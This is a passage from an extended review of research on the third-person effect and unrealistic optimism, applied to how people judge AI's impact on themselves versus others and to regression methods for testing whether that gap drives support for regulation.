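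Ford describes his heavy users as people who have seen AI tools stumble, make things up and improve rapidly, but they had probably seen little of this. According to Pew Research Center's *Survey question wording and topline* (2023), the survey asked, "Just your impression, how often do you interact with artificial intelligence (AI)?", and interviewing began less than two weeks after the release of ChatGPT. The same questionnaire counted spam filters and playlist recommendations as AI, and only 51% of respondents knew that a spam filter used it. Two people with the same email service could therefore give very different answers depending on whether they knew its spam filter used AI, so Ford may have found a difference between people who notice AI and people who don't.

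The questions Ford used, like Pew's 2026 questions, were about "impact" rather than harm, yet he treats a "major impact" on oneself as a worry. Rainie and colleagues found that 16% of adults expected AI in the workplace to help them more than it hurt them, 15% expected the reverse, 30% expected the two to balance, and 38% weren't sure. A programmer who looks forward to AI doing the dull half of her job would count as personally concerned in Ford's analysis. She has no need to reassure herself about a change she wants, so we can't tell from her answer whether people explain away the changes they fear.

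This may explain an apparent conflict with the Economic Innovation Group's poll, which did ask about threats. In that poll, workers who used AI were less worried about everyone, so the gap among them was narrower. If the gap is also narrower among Ford's heavy users, that is because more of them expect AI to affect them personally.

Ford also acknowledges that heavy users may have jobs that are more exposed to AI, and that people who already think AI matters to their work may use it more for that reason. He argues that if exposure were responsible, heavy users would expect a bigger impact on themselves even when they expected none on workers generally, and they don't (8.8% against 8.6%). This argument isn't strong, because someone who thinks AI won't affect workers much has little reason to expect it to transform her own job, however exposed that job is. Ford accepts that he can't separate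 the effect of exposure from that of vividness without much more detailed data on occupations.

His result also can't rule out a fixed habit of thinking oneself safer than others. Even among heavy users who expected a major impact on workers, about 41% didn't expect one on themselves, and some of them may have had that habit. A better test would repeat the analysis with a question about using chatbots at work. Researchers could now survey many more users. Guskin and Schreier (2026) report in *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* that 49% of US adults had used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024.

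### Two ways to have a gap without a mistake

Ford also points out that we can't tell from the size of the gap whether workers are deceiving themselves, because nobody knows their true risk and the gap can be large even when everyone is right.

Suppose that AI puts 100 people at risk of losing their jobs. Ninety of them, including nurses and plumbers, face a 5% risk, and ten translators face a 55% risk. The average risk is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55% = 10%. If a pollster asks whether they are safer than average, 90 people will correctly say yes. When a few people carry most of the risk, we should expect most people to think they are safer than average, even if none of them are overconfident.

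If the pollster in this example asks for numbers, and everyone knows the risks, the 100 people's ratings of their own risk will average 10%, the same as the risk they give for the average person. Unequal risk can therefore explain why a majority say they are safer than average, but it can't by itself explain a gap between the average ratings of one's own risk and other people's risk on a probability scale, such as the gap in the Polish survey.

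The other example concerns group size. Suppose a harm strikes one person in 100 at random. My own chance of being hit is 1%, but the chance that it strikes at least one person in a village of 500 is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%, and in a whole country it is almost certain. The AIMS gap for "people in the USA" may partly reflect this arithmetic, which would hold even if people judged their own risk accurately.

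### The dispute over unrealistic optimism

In their 2011 paper *Unrealistic optimism about future life events: A cautionary note*, Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn raised the objection that unbiased answers can look like optimism.

Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, use lung cancer, which affects about 6% of people in the UK, to show how a group can look optimistic even when everyone in it answers sensibly. Imagine people who know for certain whether they will get lung cancer, and who compare their risk with the average person's on Weinstein's scale from −3 to +3. The 6% who will get it answer +3. The other 94% have no risk, which is a little below the average of 6%, so they answer −1. The group's average is 0.06 × 3 + 0.94 × (−1) = −0.76. For the average to be zero, the 6% would have to answer almost +16, but the scale stops at +3.

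Small samples add to the problem because they are more likely to contain too few unlucky people than too many. If a sample of 100 has five future patients instead of six, the average falls to −0.80.

A further problem is that people tend to overestimate how common rare events are. Suppose 10 workers in 100 will lose their jobs to AI, but everyone believes the figure is 20. Workers look for warning signs, such as an employer testing AI on their tasks. If 80% of those who will lose their jobs see a sign, and 20% of those who won't also see one, then 26 workers in 100 see a sign. Reasoning correctly from the 20% figure, those 26 would put their own risk at 50%, and the other 74 would put theirs at about 6%. The average of all 100 estimates is about 17%, which is below the 20% they believe is typical but above the true figure of 10%. Alarming news about the workforce could therefore lead people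 to think they are safer than average, even if they have no bias in their own favor.

Not all of these problems apply to surveys about AI. Most of those surveys ask for separate ratings of oneself and others, and the Polish one used a scale from 0 to 100, which lets people at high risk give themselves high ratings. But a wider scale doesn't stop people from overestimating a rare harm. The invented numbers in the last example give a gap of under three points, about the same as the Polish gap between oneself and the average citizen, so a gap that small is weak evidence of self-deception.

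Harris and colleagues tested for wishful thinking by asking 102 female students at Cardiff University about good events as well as bad ones. Wishful thinkers should rate themselves as more likely than average to experience good events, while unbiased people should rate themselves as less likely than average to experience any rare event, good or bad. The students thought they were less likely than the average student to contract AIDS, but also less likely to marry a millionaire or live past 90. On a scale from −5 to +5, their answers averaged −0.32 for bad events and −0.46 for good ones. The perceived frequency of the events accounted for 58% of the variation in answers between events, and their desirability accounted for none.

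The students in the study may still have made a mistake, though not a self-flattering one. They may have thought hard about their own chance of marrying a millionaire and forgotten that the average student's chance was just as poor. Harris and colleagues accept that their results also fit this explanation.

*Taking Stock of Unrealistic Optimism* defends the research, arguing that the criticism applies mainly to studies that compare a group's ratings of itself with its ratings of others, and is less damaging than it seems even there. The criticism mostly doesn't apply to studies that compare people's predictions with what later happens to them. This is a fair defence of the wider field, but almost all surveys of AI harm are of the first kind.

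Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, use a different kind of experiment, in which participants estimate their chance of suffering some misfortune, learn how common it is, and then estimate again. They revise their estimates more when the news is better than expected than when it is worse. Critics attributed this to statistical quirks too, so Garrett and Sharot reanalysed data from 32 people and found that participants departed further from the correct revision after bad news than after good news. A new study of both pleasant and unpleasant everyday events also found the asymmetry. If the same thing happens with AI, a worker's worry will fall a lot when she hears that it threatens fewer jobs than she thought, but rise only a little when she hears that it threatens more. Over time this could produce a gap between the risk she sees for herself and the risk she sees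 for others.

The evidence that people flatter themselves is stronger for persuasion than for misfortune. In media studies, the gap between the effect people expect on others and on themselves depends heavily on whether the influence is desirable, and can even reverse. In Harris and colleagues' study of life events, desirability had no independent effect. So the nurse is more likely to be flattering herself when she says fake videos will fool other people than when she says other people will lose their jobs.

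### Checking confidence against performance

*Right about others, wrong about ourselves?* (Douglas and Sutton, 2004) took up Davison's question of whether people misjudge persuasion's effect on themselves or on others. It compared actual changes in attitude after persuasion with the changes people perceived. Across three studies, participants underestimated how far their own attitudes had moved but didn't overestimate how far other people's had. Vanity could explain this, but so could poor memory, since people who change their minds may forget what they used to think.

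Many people who think they are hard to fool are right. *Why we should rethink the third-person effect* (Lyons, 2022) used three nationally representative surveys of Americans, with 10,004 respondents in all, to compare beliefs about susceptibility to false news with behavioural measures of it. Of those who thought false news affected others more than themselves, 62–68% were less susceptible than average. If this belief were unrelated to actual susceptibility, we might expect about half, or somewhat more if a small number of very gullible people raised the average. The belief therefore seems to reflect some real self-knowledge, but around a third of the people who held it were no less susceptible than average.

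People seem to lack even that much self-knowledge about deepfakes. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher in Singapore, ran three studies there and in the United States, published in 2023. In all three, people thought that deepfakes influenced others more than themselves, and that they were better than others at spotting fake videos. The third study included a detection test, and the size of the gap did not predict how well people did on it. The gap was also larger among people with high cognitive ability.

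Ahmed's result probably differs from Lyons's because deepfakes are harder to judge than headlines. A reader can check a dubious headline against what she knows about politics, and people differ a lot in how much they know. If almost everyone is close to guessing, as Chen and Chiu's participants were with AI-written messages, confidence reflects little real skill. But whether someone can spot a fake is a separate question from whether it influences her. The nurse might take a fake video of a senator for real and still vote as she always has, or recognise it as fake and like him a bit less anyway. Ahmed's test shows that people with a wide gap weren't better at spotting deepfakes, which weakens one good reason for feeling safer, but it doesn't measure how much the videos changed anyone's mind.

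A comparable test for jobs will take much longer. In December 2022, Pew asked about the next 20 years, so it may not be clear until 2042 whether the workers who expected AI to transform other people's jobs but not their own were right.

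## How to test whether the gap itself changes support for regulation

Whether or not people are right to feel safer than others, the gap might change what they want from government. The obvious test is whether people with a bigger gap support regulation more, and media researchers have mostly done this. *Understanding person perceptions* (Schmierbach, Boyle and McLeod, 2008) reviewed the methods in the main articles on the third-person effect. *Do Difference Scores Make a Difference on the Third-person Effect?* (Feng, 2017) reports that 57 of the 73 articles in that review measured the gap by subtracting between people's ratings for themselves and for others.

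The nurse has a bigger gap than the plumber, but she also expects more harm to others. A correlation between the gap and support for regulation therefore doesn't show which of the two affects support.

### Keeping the two ratings separate

The remedy is to put both ratings into one equation. Let S be the presumed effect on self, O the presumed effect on others, and Y support for regulation:

Y = a + bS·S + bO·O

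Here a is a starting level of support that is the same for everyone. The coefficient bO is the expected difference in support between two people who gave the same rating for themselves, but whose ratings for others are one point apart. Likewise, bS is the expected difference between two people who gave the same rating for others, but whose ratings for themselves are one point apart. Regression finds the values of a, bS and bO that best match people's answers.

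Some researchers prefer to use the gap, D = O − S, and the total, T = O + S. This looks like a different model, but it is the same one. Since O = (T + D)/2 and S = (T − D)/2, substituting these into the equation gives:

Y = a + ((bO − bS)/2)·D + ((bO + bS)/2)·T

Both versions predict exactly the same support for every person, so neither can fit a survey better than the other.

Suppose that bS = 0.1 and bO = 0.3, so that people support regulation more if they expect harm to themselves, and more still if they expect harm to others. Three imagined people then get the following:

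| Respondent | Harm to self | Harm to others | Gap | Added to support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus mechanic | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0.1 + 1.2 = 1.3 |
| Accountant | 4 | 7 | 3 | 0.4 + 2.1 = 2.5 |
| Voice actor | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0.7 + 2.1 = 2.8 |

(Using the gap and the total gives the same answers. Their coefficients are 0.1 and 0.2, so the mechanic gets 0.1 × 3 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.3.)

The mechanic and the accountant have the same gap but support regulation to quite different degrees, and the voice actor, who has no gap, supports it most. Across these three people, the gap and support correlate at −0.65, so a researcher who looked only at the gap might conclude that feeling safer than others reduces support for regulation.

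The same equation adds 2.0, 2.4, 0.8 and 1.2 to the support of the nurse, translator, plumber and illustrator from the first section, respectively. These amounts have a correlation of +0.45 with the gap, which looks like a third-person effect. The coefficients are the same in both groups, and only the mix of people is different. This may partly explain why, as Feng notes, studies that used the gap have found conflicting results on whether it predicts support for restrictions.

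Some researchers add one of the two ratings to the equation alongside the gap, but this doesn't solve the problem. If S is held constant, the gap can grow only if O grows, so the coefficient on the gap is bO, or 0.3. If O is held constant, it is −bS, or −0.1. If the total is held constant instead, it is 0.1. The same answers therefore give three different coefficients, depending on what is held constant. Feng suspects that researchers have added whichever rating gave them a significant result.

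### What each account predicts

The strict form of the third-person effect requires bO to be positive and bS to be negative, not just bO to be larger than bS. A negative bS means that, among people who expect the same harm to others, those who expect less harm to themselves support regulation more.

Psychologists have had the same argument about whether people who overrate their own abilities are happier. In *Why Condition-Based Regression Analysis (CRA) is Indeed a Valid Test*, Humberg, Dufner and colleagues (2018) argue that happiness should be attributed to the gap between self-image and ability only if the two have regression coefficients of opposite sign. They invented four people whose happiness depends only on their self-image. Happiness still correlates with the gap at .38, although Kate, whose gap is 4, is less happy than Tom, whose gap is 1.

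The influence of presumed influence requires only a positive bO, whatever the value of bS. The table shows why researchers can easily mistake it for a strict third-person effect.

| What drives support | bS | bO | Coefficient on gap | Coefficient on total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to others raises it, harm to self lowers it | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Only harm to others matters | 0 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
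| Both raise it, harm to others more | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Both raise it equally | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

The coefficient on the gap is positive in every row except the last, but only the top row is a strict third-person effect. A strict effect requires the coefficient on the gap to be larger than the absolute value of the coefficient on the total.

For the second-person effect, researchers need to add the product of the two ratings:

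Y = a + bS·S + bO·O + c·S·O

If c is positive, each rating matters more when the other is high. Even without this term, the voice actor in the worked example supported regulation most, because the effects of two high ratings add up. So finding the most support among people who rate both harms highly is weak evidence that the combination has an effect beyond those of the two ratings separately.

A positive c isn't enough either. If bS = −0.5 and c = 0.05, even among people who rate harm to others at 7, each extra point of harm to self changes support by −0.5 + 0.05 × 7 = −0.15. Researchers therefore need to check the equation's predicted support for each combination of high and low ratings. Schmierbach's *Another Point of View* raises another possibility, which a negative c would fit, that harm to others might matter only to people who feel safe themselves.

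### Chung and Moon's reanalysis

Chung and Moon (2016), in *Is the Third-Person Effect Real?*, combined results from 13 studies of support for censorship, with 6,414 participants in total, and then reanalysed a separate dataset of 692 people. In both analyses, the presumed effect on others predicted support for censorship better than the gap did.

This fits the influence of presumed influence well. It also suggests a simpler explanation for the correlations of .11 to .15 between the gap and behaviour that Lyons and Sun cite. Suppose that only the rating of harm to others affects support (bO = 0.3 and bS = 0), that all three answers have the same variance, and that the two harm ratings correlate at 0.5. The gap will then correlate with support at 0.15 simply because it includes the rating for others. The published correlations are therefore about what we'd expect if the gap itself had no effect.

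But the reanalysis doesn't rule out a weak third-person effect. If bS were −0.1 in the same example, harm to others would correlate with support at 0.25 and the gap at only 0.20. Harm to others would still be the better predictor, even though, among people who saw the same harm to others, those who felt safer would support regulation more. To test for the effect, researchers have to look at the sign of bS.

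Even researchers who enter the two ratings separately can misread the result. *Perceived offensiveness to the self, not that to others* entered them separately for three kinds of media content, and found that presumed harm to others predicted support for censorship while presumed harm to self had no significant effect. This is evidence for the influence of presumed influence, although the paper counts it as a replication of the classic third-person effect. The paper also used a Wald test, which divides the difference between two coefficients by its standard error. That test can show that bO is larger than bS, but this can be true when both are positive, such as 0.3 and 0.1, so it doesn't show that the gap itself changes support.

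### The diamond model

The equation with the gap and the total is called the *diamond model*. Feng traces it to 1970s sociology, where researchers used it to study social mobility and people who ranked high in one respect and low in another. It appealed to media researchers because it seemed to separate the gap from a general belief that media are powerful.

*On the behavioral component of the third-person effect* (Sun, Shen and Pan, 2008) applied the diamond model to a web survey about three messages. The gap significantly predicted what people would do about each message. By the algebra above, a significant coefficient on the gap shows that bO and bS differ, but not that they have opposite signs.

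The total causes confusion too. Feng notes that some researchers have called its coefficient the second-person effect. But that coefficient is 0.15 even in the row of the table where harm to oneself makes no difference.

Feng compared the models on data from a real study. The two separate ratings and the diamond model each accounted for 60.2% of the variation in the outcome, while the gap alone accounted for 7.8%. Feng concludes that researchers should drop the diamond model because it is more complicated than the two ratings and no better. The problem with the diamond model is that people misread its coefficients, not that it is more complicated, since both versions have two predictors.

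Feng's objection to the gap as a measurement is stronger. People answer survey questions somewhat haphazardly, which adds noise to each rating. Subtracting one rating from the other removes much of what they have in common but keeps the noise in both. A measure's *reliability* is the share of its variation that isn't noise. If both ratings vary equally widely, have a reliability of 0.8 and correlate at 0.6, the reliability of the gap is (0.8 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.5, so half of the variation in the gap is noise.

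Feng recommends *polynomial regression*, which adds the square of each rating and the product of the two ratings to the equation. This allows the effect of expected harm to level off, so that going from 6 to 7 can matter less than going from 2 to 3. In Feng's own example, none of the five terms was significant. Feng takes this to mean that the gap was unimportant, but terms that are so strongly correlated can each be non-significant even when together they predict the outcome well. The method is useful only in surveys with many respondents.

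The argument continued in 2023, when *The Third-Person Effect 40 Years After Davison Penned It* (2023), a review by Richard Perloff and Lijiang Shen, prompted the essays in *Another Point of View*. Schmierbach had once recommended the diamond model, but now stresses that it only rearranges the two ratings and that a significant coefficient on the gap may reflect just one of them. McLeod, his co-author in 2008, still thinks researchers need the model to isolate the effect of the gap. Schmierbach has the stronger argument, but the diamond model does no harm if researchers convert its coefficients back. Adding the coefficients on the gap and the total gives bO, and subtracting the coefficient on the gap from the coefficient on the total gives bS.

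Another dispute is whether opposite signs can be trusted. People who expect AI to harm them usually expect it to harm others too, so expected harm to self may correlate positively with support for regulation, yet have a negative coefficient once the regression includes expected harm to others. In 2021, Fiedler argued that this pattern, called a suppressor effect, makes the test used by Humberg and colleagues inaccurate. Humberg, Dufner and colleagues (2022), in *The true role that suppressor effects play in condition-based regression analysis*, reply that such data do contain an association with the gap. They are right, because the strict third-person effect is a claim about people who expect the same harm to others. But the association may still have some other cause.

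### What a single survey can't settle

Most of these studies measure everything in a single survey. One problem with this is that a gloomy person may rate AI as harmful to herself, harmful to others and in need of regulation because she takes a dark view of most things. This would raise both bS and bO, which could make harm to others look important when it isn't, and could hide a negative bS. Researchers can ask about unrelated worries, such as crime, and adjust for them, but the adjustment depends on how well those questions measure general worry.

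Political interest could create the opposite error. In *Another Point of View*, Lyons and Sun point out that people interested in politics may have a wider gap and also be more inclined to act. Someone who follows the news closely may actually be harder to fool, and may rebut false claims online because she enjoys politics. The gap would then predict corrective action without causing it.

Support for regulation could also cause the gap. Someone who wants AI companies regulated because he dislikes their owners may rate the harm to others highly, since that is the best argument for his side. Or a third factor could affect both the gap and support for regulation. Schmierbach and his colleagues found that people who could more easily recall examples of media influence differed from others in both the size of their gap and their support for corrective action. Similarly, a news story about a pensioner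 who lost her savings to a voice-cloning scam might make readers more worried about other people and more supportive of regulation.

Even a clearly negative bS wouldn't prove that people compare themselves with others. Schmierbach notes that people who see more effect on themselves may use the medium more, and so resist restrictions on it. A student who relies on a chatbot for every essay may admit that it has a big effect on her and oppose regulation because she wants to keep using it. She might also favour some rules for the sake of younger children. These two motives would produce opposite signs even if she never compared her own safety with anyone else's.

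Who counts as "others" also matters. A respondent thinking of her own children may want different things from the government than one thinking of strangers abroad, and a high rating for the whole country may reflect concern for society as a whole (sociotropic concern). A survey that asks about only one group can't show whether bO would be the same for another.

### What an experiment would have to vary

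An experiment can deal with reverse causation by changing people's beliefs and then measuring their support. *Testing causal direction in the influence of presumed media influence* (2010) reports two such experiments. In the first, researchers changed how influential participants thought pornography was, then asked about censorship. In the second, they changed participants' beliefs about exposure to a news story on a coming sugar shortage, then asked what participants intended to do. Both results supported the influence of presumed influence, the idea that people respond to the effect they believe media has on others.

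An experiment that raises only the presumed effect on others (O) can't show whether the gap itself changes support for regulation. If O rises by two points and the presumed effect on oneself (S) stays the same, the gap also rises by two points, so support should rise whether it depends on the gap or only on O.

Researchers would need to change S and O separately. They could randomly assign accountants to four groups, each reading a different combination of two forecasts, one about accountants and one about other workers, with each forecast either alarming or reassuring. Experts disagree enough that all the forecasts could be genuine. The forecast about accountants would be more useful for distinguishing the three explanations. If it makes accountants more worried for themselves, support for regulation should fall under the strict third-person effect, stay about the same if only harm to others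 matters, and rise under the second-person effect, especially among those who also read the alarming forecast about other workers.

The researchers would have to check that each forecast changed only the rating they meant it to change, because an accountant who reads that AI can do her job may conclude that nobody's job is safe. They should also specify who the "others" are, and ideally repeat the experiment with a different group, such as the participants' own neighbours.

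The test would need many participants. If bS is −0.1 and the forecast moves the rating for self by two points, support changes by 0.2 points. If answers about regulation have a standard deviation of 1.5, the researchers would need about 1,800 participants for an 80% chance of detecting that change. The second-person effect requires testing for an interaction, which would take about four times as many participants if the interaction were the same size.

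## What studies of media and misinformation found about support for restrictions

Most of what researchers know about support for restrictions comes from one-time surveys about media such as gambling advertisements, pornography and fake news. These surveys show how often people who think others are easily influenced also want restrictions, and what else those people tend to believe, but they can't prove what causes the support.

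Someone who thinks that casino billboards tempt a lot of people to gamble may not want to ban them. They may think that a night at the casino does most people no harm, that adults should decide for themselves, that a ban wouldn't work, or that the council would enforce it badly. Researchers have studied most of these reservations, though rarely in the same survey.

### Gambling advertisements

Youn, Faber and Shah (2000) report in *Restricting Gambling Advertising and the Third-Person Effect* that most early studies found no link between the self-other gap and action. In the mid-1990s researchers began to find one for pornography, television violence and rap lyrics. A 2008 meta-analysis by Xu and Gonzenbach tested the behavioural half of Davison's hypothesis and found that people with a larger gap tended to be more willing to act against a message, for instance by censoring it. The link is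 weak, with Lyons and Sun putting the correlation across studies at about .11 to .15, and it could be due entirely to how much people think a message affects others.

In the winter of 1996, Youn and colleagues recruited 194 adults in shopping malls in a large Midwestern city where both casinos and lotteries were legal. Participants rated separately, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that casino advertisements have "a powerful effect" on them, on many adults and on many children. The averages were 2.31 for themselves, 3.83 for other adults and 3.36 for children. The researchers had expected people to worry most about children, but participants may have reasoned that children can't enter casinos.

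The gap between self and other adults is much larger than the gaps for AI. For casino and lottery advertisements together, it was 1.6 standard deviations, about five times the AIMS gap for people in the USA. Some of this comes from the wording, because an advertisement can have a powerful effect on "many adults" without affecting most adults.

Participants also said whether they wanted to restrict or ban the advertisements. After adjusting for age, sex, religiosity, gambling habits and other characteristics, those who thought the advertisements had a stronger effect on other adults were more willing to restrict casino advertising (β = .24), as were those who thought they had a stronger effect on children (β = .29). The presumed effect on oneself made no difference (β = −.01). The results for lotteries were similar but weaker. These findings fit the influence of presumed influence hypothesis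 but do not support the strict third-person effect, which would require a clearly negative coefficient for the presumed effect on oneself.

People who gambled were less willing to restrict gambling advertisements. Participants were also slightly less willing to restrict lottery advertisements than casino ones. Youn and colleagues suggest this may be because lotteries help pay for schools and other state programmes.

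The same 194 people also rated whether each effect was good or bad. Shah, Faber and Youn (1999), in *Susceptibility and Severity*, used these ratings to separate how strongly people thought an advertisement would affect someone from how harmful they thought the effect would be. Participants thought others were much more susceptible than themselves, but they rated the effect on others as only slightly worse (by 0.14 to 0.17 standard deviations).

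Yet this small gap in severity predicted support for restrictions more consistently than the big gap in susceptibility. The severity gap predicted support for restricting advertisements for gambling and for cigarettes, beer and liquor, whereas the susceptibility gap did so only for gambling. Shah and colleagues used the diamond model, so these results are coefficients on the gap between ratings for others and for oneself. Converting the severity coefficients into separate ones for each rating suggests that support rose with how bad people thought the effect on others was, and hardly changed with how bad they thought the effect on themselves was. Support for restricting gambling advertisements therefore depends at least as much on how badly people think gambling affects others as on how easily they think the advertisements sway others.

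### Protecting people from themselves

Someone can agree that gambling ruins some people and still think the council shouldn't intervene. *Paternalism* is the view that people can't always cope with such things themselves and that others should protect them. In *Behind the third-person effect*, McLeod, Detenber and Eveland (2001) built one statistical model using the presumed effect on others and another using the presumed effect on self. Paternalistic attitudes were the strongest predictor of support for censorship in both.

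This explains less than it seems to, because a person who agrees that the public needs protecting from what it watches has nearly endorsed censorship already, so the two answers are almost bound to go together. The harm and offence study, *Perceived offensiveness to the self, not that to others*, also describes the evidence on whether paternalism predicts support for censorship as mixed. But the finding helps explain why the correlation between the gap and support is so low, since two people can have the same low opinion of the public's judgement and disagree about whether to do anything.

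McLeod and colleagues also found that people assume more exposure means more influence on others, but allow for circumstances when they judge the effect on themselves. This assumption makes restriction look like the natural remedy, because less exposure should then mean less harm. Someone who also allowed for other people's circumstances might expect a ban to achieve much less.

*Efficacy Beliefs in Third-Person Effects* (Rosenthal, Detenber and Rojas, 2018) reports a survey of 1,012 Singaporeans about sexual content in films. Respondents believed that they were better than other people at regulating themselves, and that censorship was more effective on others. A film fan who is sure that he could find the uncut version online can support censorship without expecting to give anything up. If people think the same way about AI rules, feeling safe might make them more willing to accept them,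 because they expect the rules to constrain someone else.

### Harm and offence

People want to ban things out of disgust as well as concern for others. *Perceived offensiveness to the self, not that to others* compares these two reasons in a survey of 727 American adults recruited through Mechanical Turk. For pornography, beer commercials and graphic violence, participants rated how much the content would offend them and how much it would offend most other Americans. They also rated its harm, which the study defines as how likely it was to change behaviour, for example how likely beer commercials were to make them, or most other Americans, start binge drinking.

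The table shows how much support for censorship, measured on a seven-point scale, changed with each one-point increase in one rating when the other three stayed the same.

| Content | Harm to self | Harm to others | Offence to self | Offence to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pornography | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.67 | −0.04 |
| Beer commercials | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.07 |
| Graphic violence | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.02 |

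Believing that the content harmed others predicted support for censorship, but believing that it harmed oneself didn't. People who found the content offensive also wanted to censor it, while thinking that it offended others made no significant difference. An earlier survey of 544 students in Hawaii, which asked only about offence, found a similar result, except that perceived offence to others also had a small effect for heavy drinking and violence.

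The coefficients for personal offence are also much larger than those for perceived harm to others, even for violence, where one might expect harm to be the main complaint. This fits poorly with the other-protection hypothesis. A man who says that pornography corrupts the young may object mostly because he can't stand it, and cite harm to others because that is a more respectable argument. Personal offence can't fully explain support for restrictions, though, because perceived harm to others still predicted support among people who found the content equally offensive.

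The study's explanation comes from moral foundations theory, which holds that people have several kinds of moral intuition. On this account, harm to others triggers intuitions about care, while offence triggers intuitions about purity, which depend on one's own disgust. A simpler possibility is that being offended by something and wanting it gone are nearly the same attitude. For pornography, the two correlated at .73.

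Surveys about AI that ask only about harm could miss other reasons people support restrictions. For example, someone who finds AI-generated portraits of dead relatives ghoulish may want a law against them even if he doesn't expect them to fool or injure anyone.

### Fake news

Offence should matter less with fake news, because the usual complaint is that people believe it. In 2018, Jang and Kim reported that Americans who saw a larger gap between fake news's effect on others and its effect on themselves were more likely to support teaching media literacy, but less likely to support regulation. Chung and colleagues later found the same for people who thought they could use ChatGPT better than others. This pattern makes sense if people think that others are easily fooled because they lack a skill, since the obvious remedy is to teach it.

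In 2019, Baek, Kang and Kim found that support for regulating fake news was greater among people who thought it influenced both themselves and others, which is called the second-person effect. This seems to conflict with Jang and Kim's finding that people who saw a larger gap between the influence on others and on themselves supported regulation less, but both results can be true. Suppose that each extra point of perceived influence on others adds 0.1 to support, and each extra point of perceived influence on oneself adds 0.3. People who rate both highly will then support regulation most, but the coefficient on the gap will be (0.1 − 0.3)/2 = −0.1, so people with a larger gap will support regulation less.

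Not every study has found the second-person effect. The harm and offence study checked for it by testing whether the ratings for self and others strengthened each other's effect on support for censorship. None of its nine tests was significant. Fake news may differ from beer commercials, or the original finding may not be very robust.

Chung and Wihbey (2024), in *Social media regulation, third-person effect, and public views*, examined whether such results hold across countries. Their national surveys in the United States, the United Kingdom, South Korea and Mexico, run between April and September 2021, asked about government regulation of social media platforms and about content moderation by the platforms themselves. The presumed effects on self and on others both predicted support, but in different ways for the two policies. People's confidence that they could spot misinformation, and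 their opinion of other people's ability to do so, helped predict the size of the gap between the two presumed effects.

Research on fake news has mostly neglected Africa. Mudavadi and Zhang (2026), in *Others Are More Impacted by “Fake News”!*, surveyed 883 Kenyans online about fake news, which was common around the country's 2022 general election. Respondents thought it affected others more than themselves, and those who saw a larger gap supported censorship more. Jang and Kim found the opposite in the United States. In Kenya, the strength of the link between the gap and support for censorship depended on how widespread people thought fake news was.

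### Platforms and governments

In *Antecedents of support for social media content moderation and platform regulation*, Riedl, Whipple and Wallace (2021) compared support for restrictions by platforms and by government. They surveyed 1,022 American internet users in March and April 2019. On a scale from 1 to 10, respondents rated the influence of social media content, and how angry or upset it made people, at 4.81 for themselves and 7.14 for other adults. Respondents supported moderation by platforms (6.23) more than extra regulation by government (4.92).

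People who saw a stronger effect on others were more supportive of moderation by platforms (β = .16), while the effect they saw on themselves made no significant difference (β = .06). To predict support for government regulation, Riedl and colleagues instead used people's ratings of whether platforms had done more good than bad for them personally and for society. Neither rating predicted support. Because this analysis didn't include presumed harm to others, it doesn't show whether such harm would have predicted support for government regulation.

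Other attitudes mattered more, and they differed between the two kinds of rule:

| Predictor (β) | Moderation by platforms | Regulation by government |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition to censorship | −.55 | −.23 |
| Belief that platforms censor viewpoints on purpose | −.01 | .25 |
| Trust in platforms | −.01 | .19 |
| Frequency of social media use | .00 | −.19 |

Opposition to censorship was by far the best predictor of opposing moderation, partly because the questions overlap. One statement used to measure opposition to censorship favoured limits on some violent or offensive speech, which is roughly the argument for moderation.

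In the second row, people who thought that platforms censored viewpoints on purpose were more supportive of government regulation. Some of them presumably wanted the government to stop platforms from taking posts down. If so, their "support for regulation" was support for fewer restrictions on content, and there is no reason to expect that to rise with the fear that content influences others. A question about whether government should regulate AI companies more is ambiguous in the same way, since one person who says yes may want chatbots to refuse more requests and another may want a law that makes them refuse fewer.

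### A second look at the COVID-19 survey

*When it affects me* (2026), a study from South Korea, makes the clearest claim that people support restrictions only if they feel at risk themselves. It reports an online survey of 400 social media users in late August 2020, when worry about COVID-19 cases had returned after packed demonstrations in Seoul. On scales from 1 to 5, respondents on average rated the influence of COVID-19 misinformation at 2.31 on themselves and 3.48 on others, and their support for regulating it at 4.21.

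The study concluded that presumed influence on others predicts support for regulation only among people who think misinformation also affects them. Among people who rated the influence on themselves one standard deviation above average, each extra point of influence on others went with 0.48 more points of support. The figure was 0.30 among people with an average rating for themselves and 0.11, which wasn't significant, among those one standard deviation below average.

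For a typical respondent, the effect of influence on others was the 0.30 above, which was highly significant. The study also reports that influence on others had no significant effect by itself (−0.09). Because the equation includes the product of the two ratings, that coefficient applies only to a person who rates the influence on themselves at zero, which no respondent could do because the scale started at 1.

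Predicting each kind of person's level of support from the published coefficients reveals a bigger problem. In the table, "weak" and "strong" mean one standard deviation below and above the average rating.

| | Weak influence on self | Strong influence on self |
|---|---|---|
| Weak influence on others | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Strong influence on others | 4.5 | 4.3 |

Support is slightly lower among people who think that misinformation strongly influences both themselves and others (bottom right) than among people who think it strongly influences only others, so it isn't strongest when people see a shared threat. People who think that misinformation influences them but not others (top right) are the least supportive. Their unusually low support is why the rating for others makes the most difference among people who feel influenced, so the results don't show that a sense of personal risk adds to support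 for regulation.

The questions may explain this. Respondents said whether COVID-19 misinformation attracted their attention, was persuasive to them and influenced them, but not whether it harmed them. Someone who is persuaded by the claim that garlic wards off the virus probably half believes it, and is unlikely to want the government to ban it. Feeling influenced by a message is very different from feeling threatened by it. With AI, the difference is most obvious for jobs, where a person can feel badly threatened without being persuaded of anything.

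### Alarm about gullible people

Altay and Acerbi take a more sceptical view in *People believe misinformation is a threat because they assume others are gullible* (2023), arguing that people are alarmed about misinformation largely because they think others fall for it more easily than they do themselves. In their surveys in the United Kingdom and the United States, people who more strongly believed that others were easier to fool also considered misinformation more dangerous. If Altay and Acerbi are right, some of the demand for restrictions may rest on a belief that other people are gullible rather than on evidence about what misinformation does. Youn and colleagues similarly warned that a ban on gambling advertisements would probably not protect anyone if it was based on an exaggerated idea of their influence.

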